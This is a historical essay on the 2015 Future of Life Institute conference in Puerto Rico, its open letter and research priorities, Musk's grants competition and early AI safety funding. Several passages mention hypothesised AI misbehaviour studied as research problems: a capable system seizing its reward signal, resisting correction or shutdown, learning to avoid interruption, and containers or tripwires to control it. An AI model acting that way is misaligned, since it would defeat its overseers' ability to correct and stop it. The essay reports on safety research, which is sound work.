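The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old when it held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Max Tegmark and his co-founders were mostly not AI researchers, so they relied on the reputations of established figures in the field. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-person scientific committee that included Horvitz and Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (which Google had bought a year earlier), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook most AI students used. Jaan Tallinn funded the event, which FLI and CSER helped to organise.

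About 80 people came, according to FLI's review of 2015 (Conn, 2015). The organisers invited no journalists and did not make the conference public until it was over. They also applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people use what they hear at a meeting but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. FLI went further and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It later published the attendees' names and many of their slides.

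The rule let a Google executive or a professor with a reputation to protect think aloud about superintelligence without the press reporting it. It also meant that no outsider recorded who objected or how strongly.

The programme built up gradually to its most disputed subject, the possibility of an intelligence explosion. On Saturday morning participants heard one review talk each on law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and its long-term future. They spent the afternoon on jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how researchers might build human-level AI, and the programme explicitly deferred questions about machines' goals until four o'clock. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Monday morning covered law and ethics. On both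 full days, the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small-group sessions on the beach.

Someone who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still spend most of the conference on self-driving cars, unemployment and liability. The people who worried about superintelligence had a quarter of the main sessions, which came after attendees had spent a day and a half talking together.

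### The letter and the research priorities

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of an open letter and a longer list of research priorities. The letter circulated at the conference, and Conn writes that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end. FLI published it on 11 January. A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) names Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three most prominent researchers in deep learning, among the signatories. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, but people from any profession could do so, so the total is weak evidence of opinion among AI researchers.

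The letter was short and mild, and the substance was in the attached document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half begins with economics and law, and asks, for instance, which jobs machines will take over first, and who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. It then turns to computer science and sorts the ways in which an AI system can go wrong under four headings:

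- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified ("Did I build the system right?"). Researchers had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking the whole program mathematically against its specification. It is harder for a robot, which has to act in surroundings that its designers only partly know.
- Validity means that a system which meets its specification also does what people wanted ("Did I build the right system?"). If the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner tell it to collect as much dirt as possible, it can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again, for ever. They should have specified a clean floor.
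- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system. One example is hardware and software that block whole classes of exploitable bugs, such as Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed much of the internet in 2014.
- Control means that people can still step in after the system has started running. The designers of a partly automated car, for example, need a safe way for it to hand the wheel back to the driver.

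A proof that a system is safe shows that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system will meet certain requirements. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true or that the requirements are the right ones, and in the vacuum cleaner example the requirements were wrong. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check them against.

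The long-term half concerns machines that surpass people at most mental tasks, and it uses the same four headings. Under verification, Russell and colleagues include the problem of proving things about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself. They explain the Löbian obstacle in a sentence and cite MIRI and Nik Weaver.

Under validity, they asked whether a concept a machine has learned from examples will still mean the same thing in radically new circumstances. They also expected a very capable system that learns from rewards to try to seize control of the reward signal, a larger-scale version of the vacuum cleaner problem. One possible remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Security now included "containers" for an AI system that might itself be the attacker. Control included the shutdown problem that Yudkowsky had tried out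 on Jacob Steinhardt in 2013, and the tendency of machines with almost any goal to gather resources.

At least eight of the works they cited had MIRI researchers among their authors. A few months earlier, hardly anyone outside a small circle had read those papers. Now they were cited alongside work on operating systems and car safety, in a document that the president of AAAI had helped to improve. The shared headings probably helped too, because someone who had spent a career verifying aircraft software could see the long-term problem as a harder version of a familiar one.

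Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of superintelligence negligible. They did not claim it was likely, but argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

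The argument is good, but the comparison with insurance overstates how certain the benefit is. An insurer pays out when the house burns down, but research on machines that nobody has yet built may not apply to the ones that arrive. The case for the research therefore also depends on the chance that early work will help. Open Philanthropy's reviewers raised the same doubt about MIRI a year later.

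Russell and colleagues also presented their document as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work, and quoted its call for research on verifying complex systems. They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but replaced its scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" with an ellipsis. They also left out its advice to reassure the public. A reader who knew the panel only from this quotation would think its views were closer to the 2015 position than they were.

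### What the signatures meant

Most reports of a consensus in San Juan come from people who organised the conference or benefited from it. Conn worked for FLI. Nate Soares wrote his account on the eve of a MIRI fundraiser. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the conference might prove "a pivotal moment", ran the centre that Tallinn had co-founded. Their accounts are probably honest, but they don't make clear what the participants agreed on. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that, according to most experts, human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away.

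Within days, Selman told Popular Science, for its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying it was a job for "a few people", much as a few physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that journalists had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

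The reporter had little patience with alarm about AI and described the researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as an extreme minority. After Musk announced $10 million for research through FLI, the reporter had to add an update conceding that he had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject.

Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz were second and third on the list of signatories. On 26 January they published an article, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction" and named three risks they took seriously: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows an instruction literally with results nobody wanted. They asked governments and philanthropists to fund more research on all three, and urged people not to put AI in charge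 of dangerous systems without strong assurance that it would behave properly.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what this meant. In the discussion now called *Misleading title removed*, the person who posted the article thought it played down the danger and complained that nobody in mainstream academia was working on how to control a superintelligence. Another reader replied that the article mentioned one of MIRI's open problems, which Soares had presented at a workshop that Dietterich attended a few days later.

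Both readers had a point. The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem has the same structure as Bostrom's paperclip example, and Dietterich and Horvitz accepted the mechanism in that example but not its scale. Their view had not changed by October, when their *Rise of Concerns about AI* again dismissed the fear of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence.

Other researchers rejected the whole discussion. Oren Etzioni, who had been on the 2009 panel and now ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had replied to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking a month before the conference. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his argument that their fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He said that a calculator does not start making calculations of its own, and that the AI of the day could not pass a science test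 for nine-year-olds. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said the argument was "really about religion", much as Horvitz had said in 2009.

Etzioni was right that a system can be intelligent without acting on its own, but the distinction has offered little protection because companies have since added autonomy to make AI more useful. In a 1994 paper that Russell and colleagues quoted, he and Daniel Weld had already warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe.

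A signature on the letter therefore showed that a researcher thought work on safe and reliable AI worthwhile, but not that he or she expected machines to escape human control. The 2009 panel had also thought such work worthwhile, and the two groups' formal recommendations differ less than the accounts of the meetings suggest. The biggest change was in the question. Horvitz and Selman reported that researchers generally did not find a catastrophe plausible. Russell and colleagues asked whether anyone could rule one out confidently enough to justify doing no research, and it was much easier for a doubter to agree with them.

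### Why the second meeting ended differently

Some researchers had also changed their minds, and Selman tried to explain why in San Juan. In his slides for the Sunday session, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear.

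Selman reasoned that AI researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning, search and logical inference, but all of these methods needed information about the machine's surroundings that no system could provide. Even Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, researchers could connect all the older methods to the real world. The networks used ideas from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more computing power and data, which many researchers had not foreseen. Selman also pointed to commercial investment on a scale the field had never seen.

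This is the best single explanation of the timing. It applies to people who never went to Puerto Rico, such as Hinton and LeCun, and it fits the short-term half of the priorities document well, because once cars can see, companies will soon sell them. It fits the long-term half less well. Etzioni had watched the same progress and was not persuaded, and Selman still thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. Smith's summary of the 2026 report lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, so even the people whose opinions had shifted by 2015 underestimated how far AI would advance in these fields.

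Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out six months before the conference, and Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, credits it, along with the conference and FLI's open letters, for the change in researchers' attitudes. The book gave the organisers the clearer definitions of the different kinds of intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel had asked for. Russell and colleagues cited it on containing a dangerous system, on giving a machine goals of limited scope and on specifying goals indirectly. There is much less sign that it converted sceptics, since Etzioni, Lanier, Dietterich and Horvitz all dismissed the worst fears after it appeared. Its larger effect on the conference may have been to interest Musk, who was not an AI researcher but whose presence and money made the conference news.

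The two meetings had very different guest lists. AAAI's leaders chose established AI researchers for the 2009 panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of 77 people invited to San Juan, only five of whom had served on the panel: Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell, Margaret Boden and David Parkes. Horvitz was on the organising committee but is not among the 77. About 20 of the 77 worked for or had helped to found MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI, and 11 came from Google, including DeepMind. The list also included economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors.

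A quarter of the guests had therefore come to persuade the others or had already been persuaded. The proportion was higher in the session on the intelligence explosion, where the speakers and panellists included Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity. This must explain some of the agreement that Soares noticed, but it cannot explain why researchers who were not there signed later. The mix of guests was deliberate but hardly a trick, since FLI wanted the two groups to meet, which AAAI had not attempted.

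The prepared text mattered at least as much, in my reading of the evidence, because it turned a friendly weekend into a public commitment.

The chairs of the 2009 panel wrote up the discussion themselves about six months after the meeting, and nobody had to sign anything. In 2015 a draft was ready to discuss, people who might have objected could suggest changes, and FLI published the letter six days after the conference ended. Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich are among those Russell and colleagues thanked for comments. The wording they helped to settle was broad enough for Selman and Yudkowsky to sign for quite different reasons, but this was also a weakness, because signing committed nobody to any particular view of the long-term danger.

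Selman did not think researchers had agreed on what to do. His slides take the comparison with the 1975 meeting further than he and Horvitz had in 2009. The biologists' experiments had put people in the laboratory at immediate risk, and physical containment dealt with much of that risk. AI had no equivalent. Researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he thought, but not the face recognition or self-driving technology that such drones would use. He hoped instead for safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI program to monitor a running one.

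His guess about drones was a good one. That July Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, presented a second FLI letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Horvitz and Etzioni. By then Selman and Russell had also become research advisers to MIRI, six months after Selman told a reporter that superintelligence was not much of a worry. In January 2017 FLI held a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar (CSER 2017).

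Money explains more about what happened after the two meetings than about what people concluded at them. Tallinn's support paid for the Puerto Rico conference, but it did not pay anyone to agree, and Musk announced his gift only after the letter was out. Horvitz and Selman had recommended research in 2009 without naming a funder, so a professor who read their report and wanted to verify the behaviour of complex systems had to compete for the same grants as before. In January 2015, by contrast, a professor who signed the letter could apply to FLI for money within weeks.

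## The 2015 grants competition

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the open letter, Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Some of the signatories had meant less than that, but within a week FLI was offering them money to work on AI safety.

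### From the gift to the awards

FLI set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first competition and kept the other $4 million for later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI released its request for proposals on 22 January, accepted initial proposals until 1 March and full proposals until 17 May, and announced the awards on 1 July. The grants began on 1 September, less than eight months after Musk's announcement.

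For the first round, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required only a rough budget, a CV and a summary, which was 300 to 500 words for an ordinary project. A panel chosen by FLI screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and in late June a panel of scientists ranked them.

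FLI would not pay for research meant to make AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became much more capable than it was then. Researchers could also propose work on a near-term problem if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards the long-term goal. Reviewers scored proposals by their expected benefit per dollar.

Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied, and Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their requests at $105 million, or about $350,000 each. The applications were only slightly better evidence than signatures on the open letter that academics would work on the subject. Signing took no effort, but applying took only 500 words and offered a chance at about $350,000.

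The 37 winning applications were for 32 research projects, one policy centre, and four conferences or courses. FLI has given different totals for the awards. It announced about $7 million and later reported $7.1 million, but the sums in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists $6.5 million. The $7.1 million figure may refer to the money available, which was nearly $7.2 million including Open Philanthropy's contribution. By that autumn the grantees had received more than $2 million, according to FLI's *September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). FHI and MIRI together had spent less than that on AI safety in all of 2014.

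### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely because the competition was the first to offer mainstream academics grants for AI safety. The Open Philanthropy Project's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how Howie Lempel, the organisation's programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without money. Open Philanthropy also feared that good researchers would lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them down. In May it told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. After its staff attended the panel's final meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals that the panel had judged strongest.

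Open Philanthropy's staff affected which projects were chosen as well as how many. According to Open Philanthropy Project's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and Open Philanthropy believes that they would have failed without him. Four of the ten went on to win grants, so about one in nine of the winners probably reached the second round because of an adviser to a donor that had not yet given any money.

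FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on the quality of the proposals. After the first round, FLI sent an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff read them and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They still thought the applicants were strong overall. FLI's staff read both of Open Philanthropy's accounts before publication, which may have made the accounts less critical. Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties between its own staff and the applicants.

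### What the money paid for

FLI had expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education. Going by the projects' titles, about 60% went to computer science and about a quarter to policy and long-range strategy, leaving much less than planned for the other subjects.

Most of the policy money went to one joint research centre, for which FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge received $1.5 million (about £1 million). The award was more than a fifth of the competition's money, and both institutes already belonged to the field. FLI wanted a centre that would compare possible AI policies, such as national or global rules and compulsory or voluntary ones, by whether anyone could enforce them and verify compliance. In the proposal, quoted in Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term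 impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), the applicants promised to focus on the strategic implications of AI systems that exceed human abilities. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

The Oxford grant also paid for technical work, including *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). A machine that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid situations in which people tend to interrupt it. The paper describes a way to keep interruptions from affecting what the machine learns.

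Three projects dealt with how a machine could learn what people want. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest sum for any research project. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes his aim as giving AI systems an ability similar to people's ability to infer each other's wishes from behaviour and help accordingly.

Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on a flaw in existing methods of inferring people's preferences, which assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If someone put off a tax return until the last night, a program built on that assumption would infer that they preferred to do it then. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Evans planned to include procrastination, impulsiveness and limited foresight in the program's model of a person, and to compare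 its inferences with what people said they preferred.

Paul Christiano received $50,000 for a different approach, in which the machine does what it predicts its human overseer would decide, instead of asking each time. He noted that the machine might predict wrongly, and that some decisions might be too complex for the overseer to judge without help.

Thomas Dietterich, who that January had called doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction, received $200,000. He wanted AI systems to behave cautiously in situations their designers had not anticipated. His system would detect that a situation was unfamiliar, rule out actions that might be unsafe, and only then look for the most useful one, asking people for help where necessary. FLI had hoped to attract research on near-term problems like this, and Dietterich did not need to believe in superintelligence to do it.

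The panel funded both MIRI's mathematical approach and an alternative to it. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to build simplified models of problems such as designing an agent that does not resist correction. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 for a project whose summary dismissed the usual proof-based approach as "not proving much at all". He proposed a machine that changes itself in small, reversible steps and keeps a change only if later experience supports it.

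Other grants went to Heather Roff, to study how people can keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons ($136,918), and to Michael Webb, to work on the economics of a transition to AI ($76,318). AI Impacts, the forecasting project, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that this grant and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over.

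### How the rules shaped the results

Musk's money had to be paid out in three equal annual instalments of $2 million. A three-year project drew a similar sum from each instalment, but a one-year project drew only on the first. If the panel chose any short projects, the first $2 million would therefore run out while some of the money for later years would be left unallocated. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, so it could cover the shortfall. Lempel also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, and many applicants who had asked for one or two years of funding agreed to spread it over a longer period.

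Because of the way FLI held the money, it paid even the long grants as a series of one-year grants. This made it hard for a professor to promise a student or an assistant three years' pay, and some grantees said so.

FLI also limited overheads to 15% of a grant. Overheads are what a university charges for its buildings and administration, and American universities usually charge much more on government grants. The limit left more of each dollar for research. But a university had to agree to it, and some applicants did not know whether or when they should negotiate.

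The advice on budgets probably mattered most. FLI had advertised project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round it emailed applicants that it expected projects of $250,000 to succeed much more often than projects of $500,000, and projects of $100,000 to succeed significantly more often still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", it added. The advice proved accurate, as ten of the 32 research projects received less than $100,000, the median was about $130,000, and nobody except the Oxford and Cambridge centre came near $500,000.

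There is a case for doing this, because a new field needs people and many small grants introduce more people to it than a few large ones. However, applicants learned from the email that they should expect less money just as they had to decide whether to write a 15-page proposal. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds.

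Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why so few of the winners worked on deep learning, but it never had the chance to ask the people who left. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks, Fuxin Li's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong* ($121,642), although titles are a rough guide. Companies were also competing to hire deep learning researchers in 2015, so a small grant may have had little appeal to them however FLI had worded its emails. Whatever the cause, the gap was serious, because companies went on to build powerful AI with deep learning.

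In 2017 Open Philanthropy noticed that many of the projects were running for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. It was surprised, although two years earlier it had described the pressure on budgets and helped to stretch some of them. A typical project probably received less than this average. Dividing $6.7 million by 37 awards and three years gives almost exactly $60,000, so the figure seems to include the $1.5 million centre. The 32 research projects alone averaged about $50,000 a year, if all of them lasted three years.

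### What the grants produced

By the end of 2016, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The grants had paid for only 15 of the workshops, and at most of the others the grantees were presumably speakers or guests. The grants had also paid for five academic courses.

Open Philanthropy used the same totals in its April 2017 assessment, but also tried to judge how valuable the projects were and whether they would have happened anyway. Most of the judgments came from Daniel Dewey, who was not an outside evaluator, since he had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. He had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in his ratings. Open Philanthropy also named very few projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

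| Number of projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 (policy and strategy) | Some would probably have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them |
| 8 (effective altruists and their organisations) | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
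| 2 (CFAR and its summer school, SPARC) | Probably valuable, and it had since funded both directly |

These groups cover at most 29 projects, and Open Philanthropy gave no opinion of the rest. By its estimate, then, about a third of the projects were clearly worth having. If the ratings are right, that is a respectable result for a first attempt in a field with so few experienced reviewers.

Open Philanthropy also asked which projects existed because of its money. About eight had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, and its $1.186 million was very close to the cost of eight average research projects. Judging by their first-year reports, six seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might not have depended on Open Philanthropy's contribution, because FLI might have funded them anyway by cutting everyone else's budgets. Lempel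 thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

The paper count has the same weakness. FLI lists MIRI's paper on logical induction under Fallenstein's grant, but MIRI had been working towards that result before the competition and had other donors, so it would very probably have produced the paper without FLI. Evans's papers on learning from people who make mistakes are better candidates for work that depended on the grants, since they came directly out of the project he had proposed.

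The competition may have mattered more for its effect on researchers who were not already committed to AI safety. Open Philanthropy believed that it had prompted people in neighbouring fields to think about how they could contribute, and had made the subject more respectable. It praised a 2016 machine-learning workshop that Jacob Steinhardt organised with a grant from the competition. But it could not say how large these benefits were. Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and the rapid progress of deep learning were also encouraging researchers to take safety seriously in those years.

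FLI could have separated the competition's effect from other influences by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The grants probably changed little if the losers went on to do as much safety research as the winners, and a lot if the losers dropped the subject. The rejected proposals were confidential, and neither funder seems to have published such a comparison.

### Research under a new label

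After the competition, Open Philanthropy was more concerned that some researchers might describe a project as AI safety and then do work they would have done anyway, without trying to find or solve any open problem in the field. It did not accuse anyone or say how common this was.

The competition's rules made it easy for researchers to honestly present work close to their existing projects as AI safety research. Almost any work on reliable software or accurate inference could be a first step towards safe advanced AI, and FLI had invited proposals of that kind. The small budgets probably encouraged this too, since $60,000 a year is too little for a professor to build a new research group but enough to put a student on the nearest existing project.

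FLI had said it would not fund work on making AI more capable, but some of the papers it listed under its grants are hard to separate from such work. Under a $250,000 grant to Stefano Ermon of Stanford, it listed a paper on using hash functions to speed up certain probability calculations. Under Russell's grant, it listed a method that lets a planning program look further ahead by grouping similar situations together. FLI added a note on why each paper was useful. Its note on the planning paper was about giving artificial agents more foresight, which sounds like making AI more capable.

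Neither paper proves that anyone relabelled old work. Scientists often thank several funders in one paper, and Ermon had openly proposed to work on reliable inference, so he delivered what the panel had chosen. His later career even points the other way. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists a second grant to him of $100,000 for work on value alignment, a subject much closer to the field's central concerns. (The second competition accepted only proposals related to AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task, so he could hardly have applied with the old subject.)

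In its rules for that second round, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the Future of Life Institute calls repackaging a mainstream research programme "fishing for money" and says it will neither fund nor renew such projects. The rule is hard to enforce because reviewers can see what a researcher proposes to do, but not what the same researcher would have done without the grant.

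### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

A $7 million private competition could have had a much larger effect by changing how governments spend research money. Open Philanthropy suggested two cases, one involving the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the other involving DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Some evidence supports the NSF case. Hector Muñoz-Avila, a programme director there, contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), dated 28 August, clearly resembles FLI's call. It invited research to "ensure that intelligent systems behave as intended", including once they are in use and when they modify themselves.

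NSF's letter offered no new money, however. NSF wrote that it was "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete with all the others in an existing programme called Robust Intelligence. Researchers learned that NSF would consider the subject, which was some help to anyone who had to persuade a head of department. The letter came out four days before FLI's grants began, so the grants' results cannot have influenced it. Most of the credit belongs to the open letter and Russell's reputation. Open Philanthropy similarly concluded that academics like Russell may have more influence over government funders than it had supposed.

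NSF opened a dedicated AI safety programme only in 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* justifies the programme by the rapid growth of AI systems and their use where mistakes have serious consequences. Both would have been obvious by then even without the 2015 competition.

The only evidence linking the competition to DARPA's programme on explainable AI is timing. DARPA began planning the programme in 2015, when newspapers were publishing a lot of speculation about superintelligence, so the publicity may have helped. Open Philanthropy thought the programme "may be related" to the interest the competition had aroused, but admitted that it had no specific information about a causal link.

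But the agency had sufficient reasons of its own. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the best-performing machine-learning methods were often the hardest to understand, which was a practical problem for the military. An intelligence analyst has to decide which of a program's many alerts are false alarms, and the operator of an autonomous vehicle has to know when to trust it. Six years before the competition, the AAAI panel had also recommended research on systems that explain their reasoning.

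Both cases fit poorly with FLI's own rule that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for NSF or DARPA. FLI gave $200,000 to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University to make AI systems explain their decisions. Less than two years after that grant began, DARPA was paying eleven teams to build explainable systems. FLI may have spotted the subject early, or it may have paid for work that the government would soon have funded anyway.

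### The second round

FLI opened its second competition in December 2017, using another part of Musk's gift. It judged that many of the new groups and funders in AI safety were concentrating on fairly short-term problems, so it limited this round to research on AI that could outperform people at every mental task. It kept the 15% limit on overheads. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 181 applications for a total of $47 million. Ten of them received a total of $2 million. The average grant was about $200,000, up from about $150,000 for the 2015 research projects, but only one applicant in 18 succeeded, down from about one in eight.

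Evans won again, receiving $225,000 for a project on combining people's thinking with AI. He and Ermon were the only lead researchers to win in both rounds. The two competitions account for at most $8 million of the $10 million Musk had promised, and the lists of awards do not show where the rest went. The Open Philanthropy Project also gave FLI $100,000, mainly to help it run another request for proposals.

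When FLI announced the new grants in July 2018, the longest grants from the first round still had a month to run. Viktoriya Krakovna said the first round had supported more than 40 papers, but FLI had already reported that many by the end of 2016. FLI had promised that grantees would report every year, and Open Philanthropy had said it would find out why the budgets were so low, but neither appears to have published a final assessment.

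## From individual donors to foundation money

Musk's $10 million was nearly six times what FHI and MIRI together spent on AI safety in 2014. For most of the years before his gift, the field's money had come from a few wealthy individuals, many small donors and funds that FHI, at Oxford, raised for broader research.

### Who paid before the foundations

The Singularity Institute could accept donations from April 2001. Its best-known appeals were matching challenges, in which a rich backer promises to double other people's gifts up to a limit. Peter Thiel led a $100,000 challenge in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's board of advisers just before it closed. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in gifts, according to Timelines Wiki. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter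 novel. From 2017 the donors also included people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, among them Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Tallinn explained his reasons in a 2011 exchange with Holden Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011). He valued the Singularity Summit as a place to spread the ideas, and he wanted research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from the norm. Thiel's reasons are harder to establish. Karnofsky, who had watched him speak at Summits, thought Thiel disagreed with the institute, because he wanted faster innovation in general.

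The sums were small. The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, and that year thieves took $118,803, more than a fifth of it. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered the theft. MIRI's revenue was $1,237,557 in 2014, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and it spent $1.65 million in 2015.

FHI was about the same size, with an annual budget of roughly $1 million in 2013, but that money covered all its research subjects. James Martin's school at Oxford gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on systemic risk in its industry, and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the shares of FHI's funding at 60% from the Martin School and 20% each from Amlin and private donors, evidently leaving out research grants such as those from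 the European Union and FLI.

FHI's dependence on academic grants could also put off private donors. In a comment that Sandberg reprints, someone at FHI feared that these donors would judge it unfavorably for the less relevant work it did for those grants.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had first met the institute's supporters in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that there were "enormous risks and upsides associated with artificial intelligence", but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and on 11 May 2012 he gave his full answer in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, where most of the institute's supporters would see it.

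His first objection was that a machine built to be "Friendly" would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument for its machine's safety, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof could contain a mistake, as proofs in cryptography often do even after decades of practice. It could also be valid but use the wrong definition of safety, or the machine could have the right goal and a faulty picture of the world. Complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and this plan allowed no test before the machine was released.

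Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, largely agreed and added further ways to fail. He answered that not trying would be worse, because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly machine. The first objection therefore counted against the institute only if there was a safer way to build advanced AI.

Karnofsky distinguished an "agent", which works out the action that would best achieve some aim and carries it out, from a "tool", which only displays that action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver into taking that route would serve. Nearly all existing software could run this way, so he thought it should be the default picture of advanced AI too. People could then use a powerful tool to study how to make a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

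He also addressed the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would hardly slow down to apply the institute's theory, so the remedy for that danger was security rather than mathematics.

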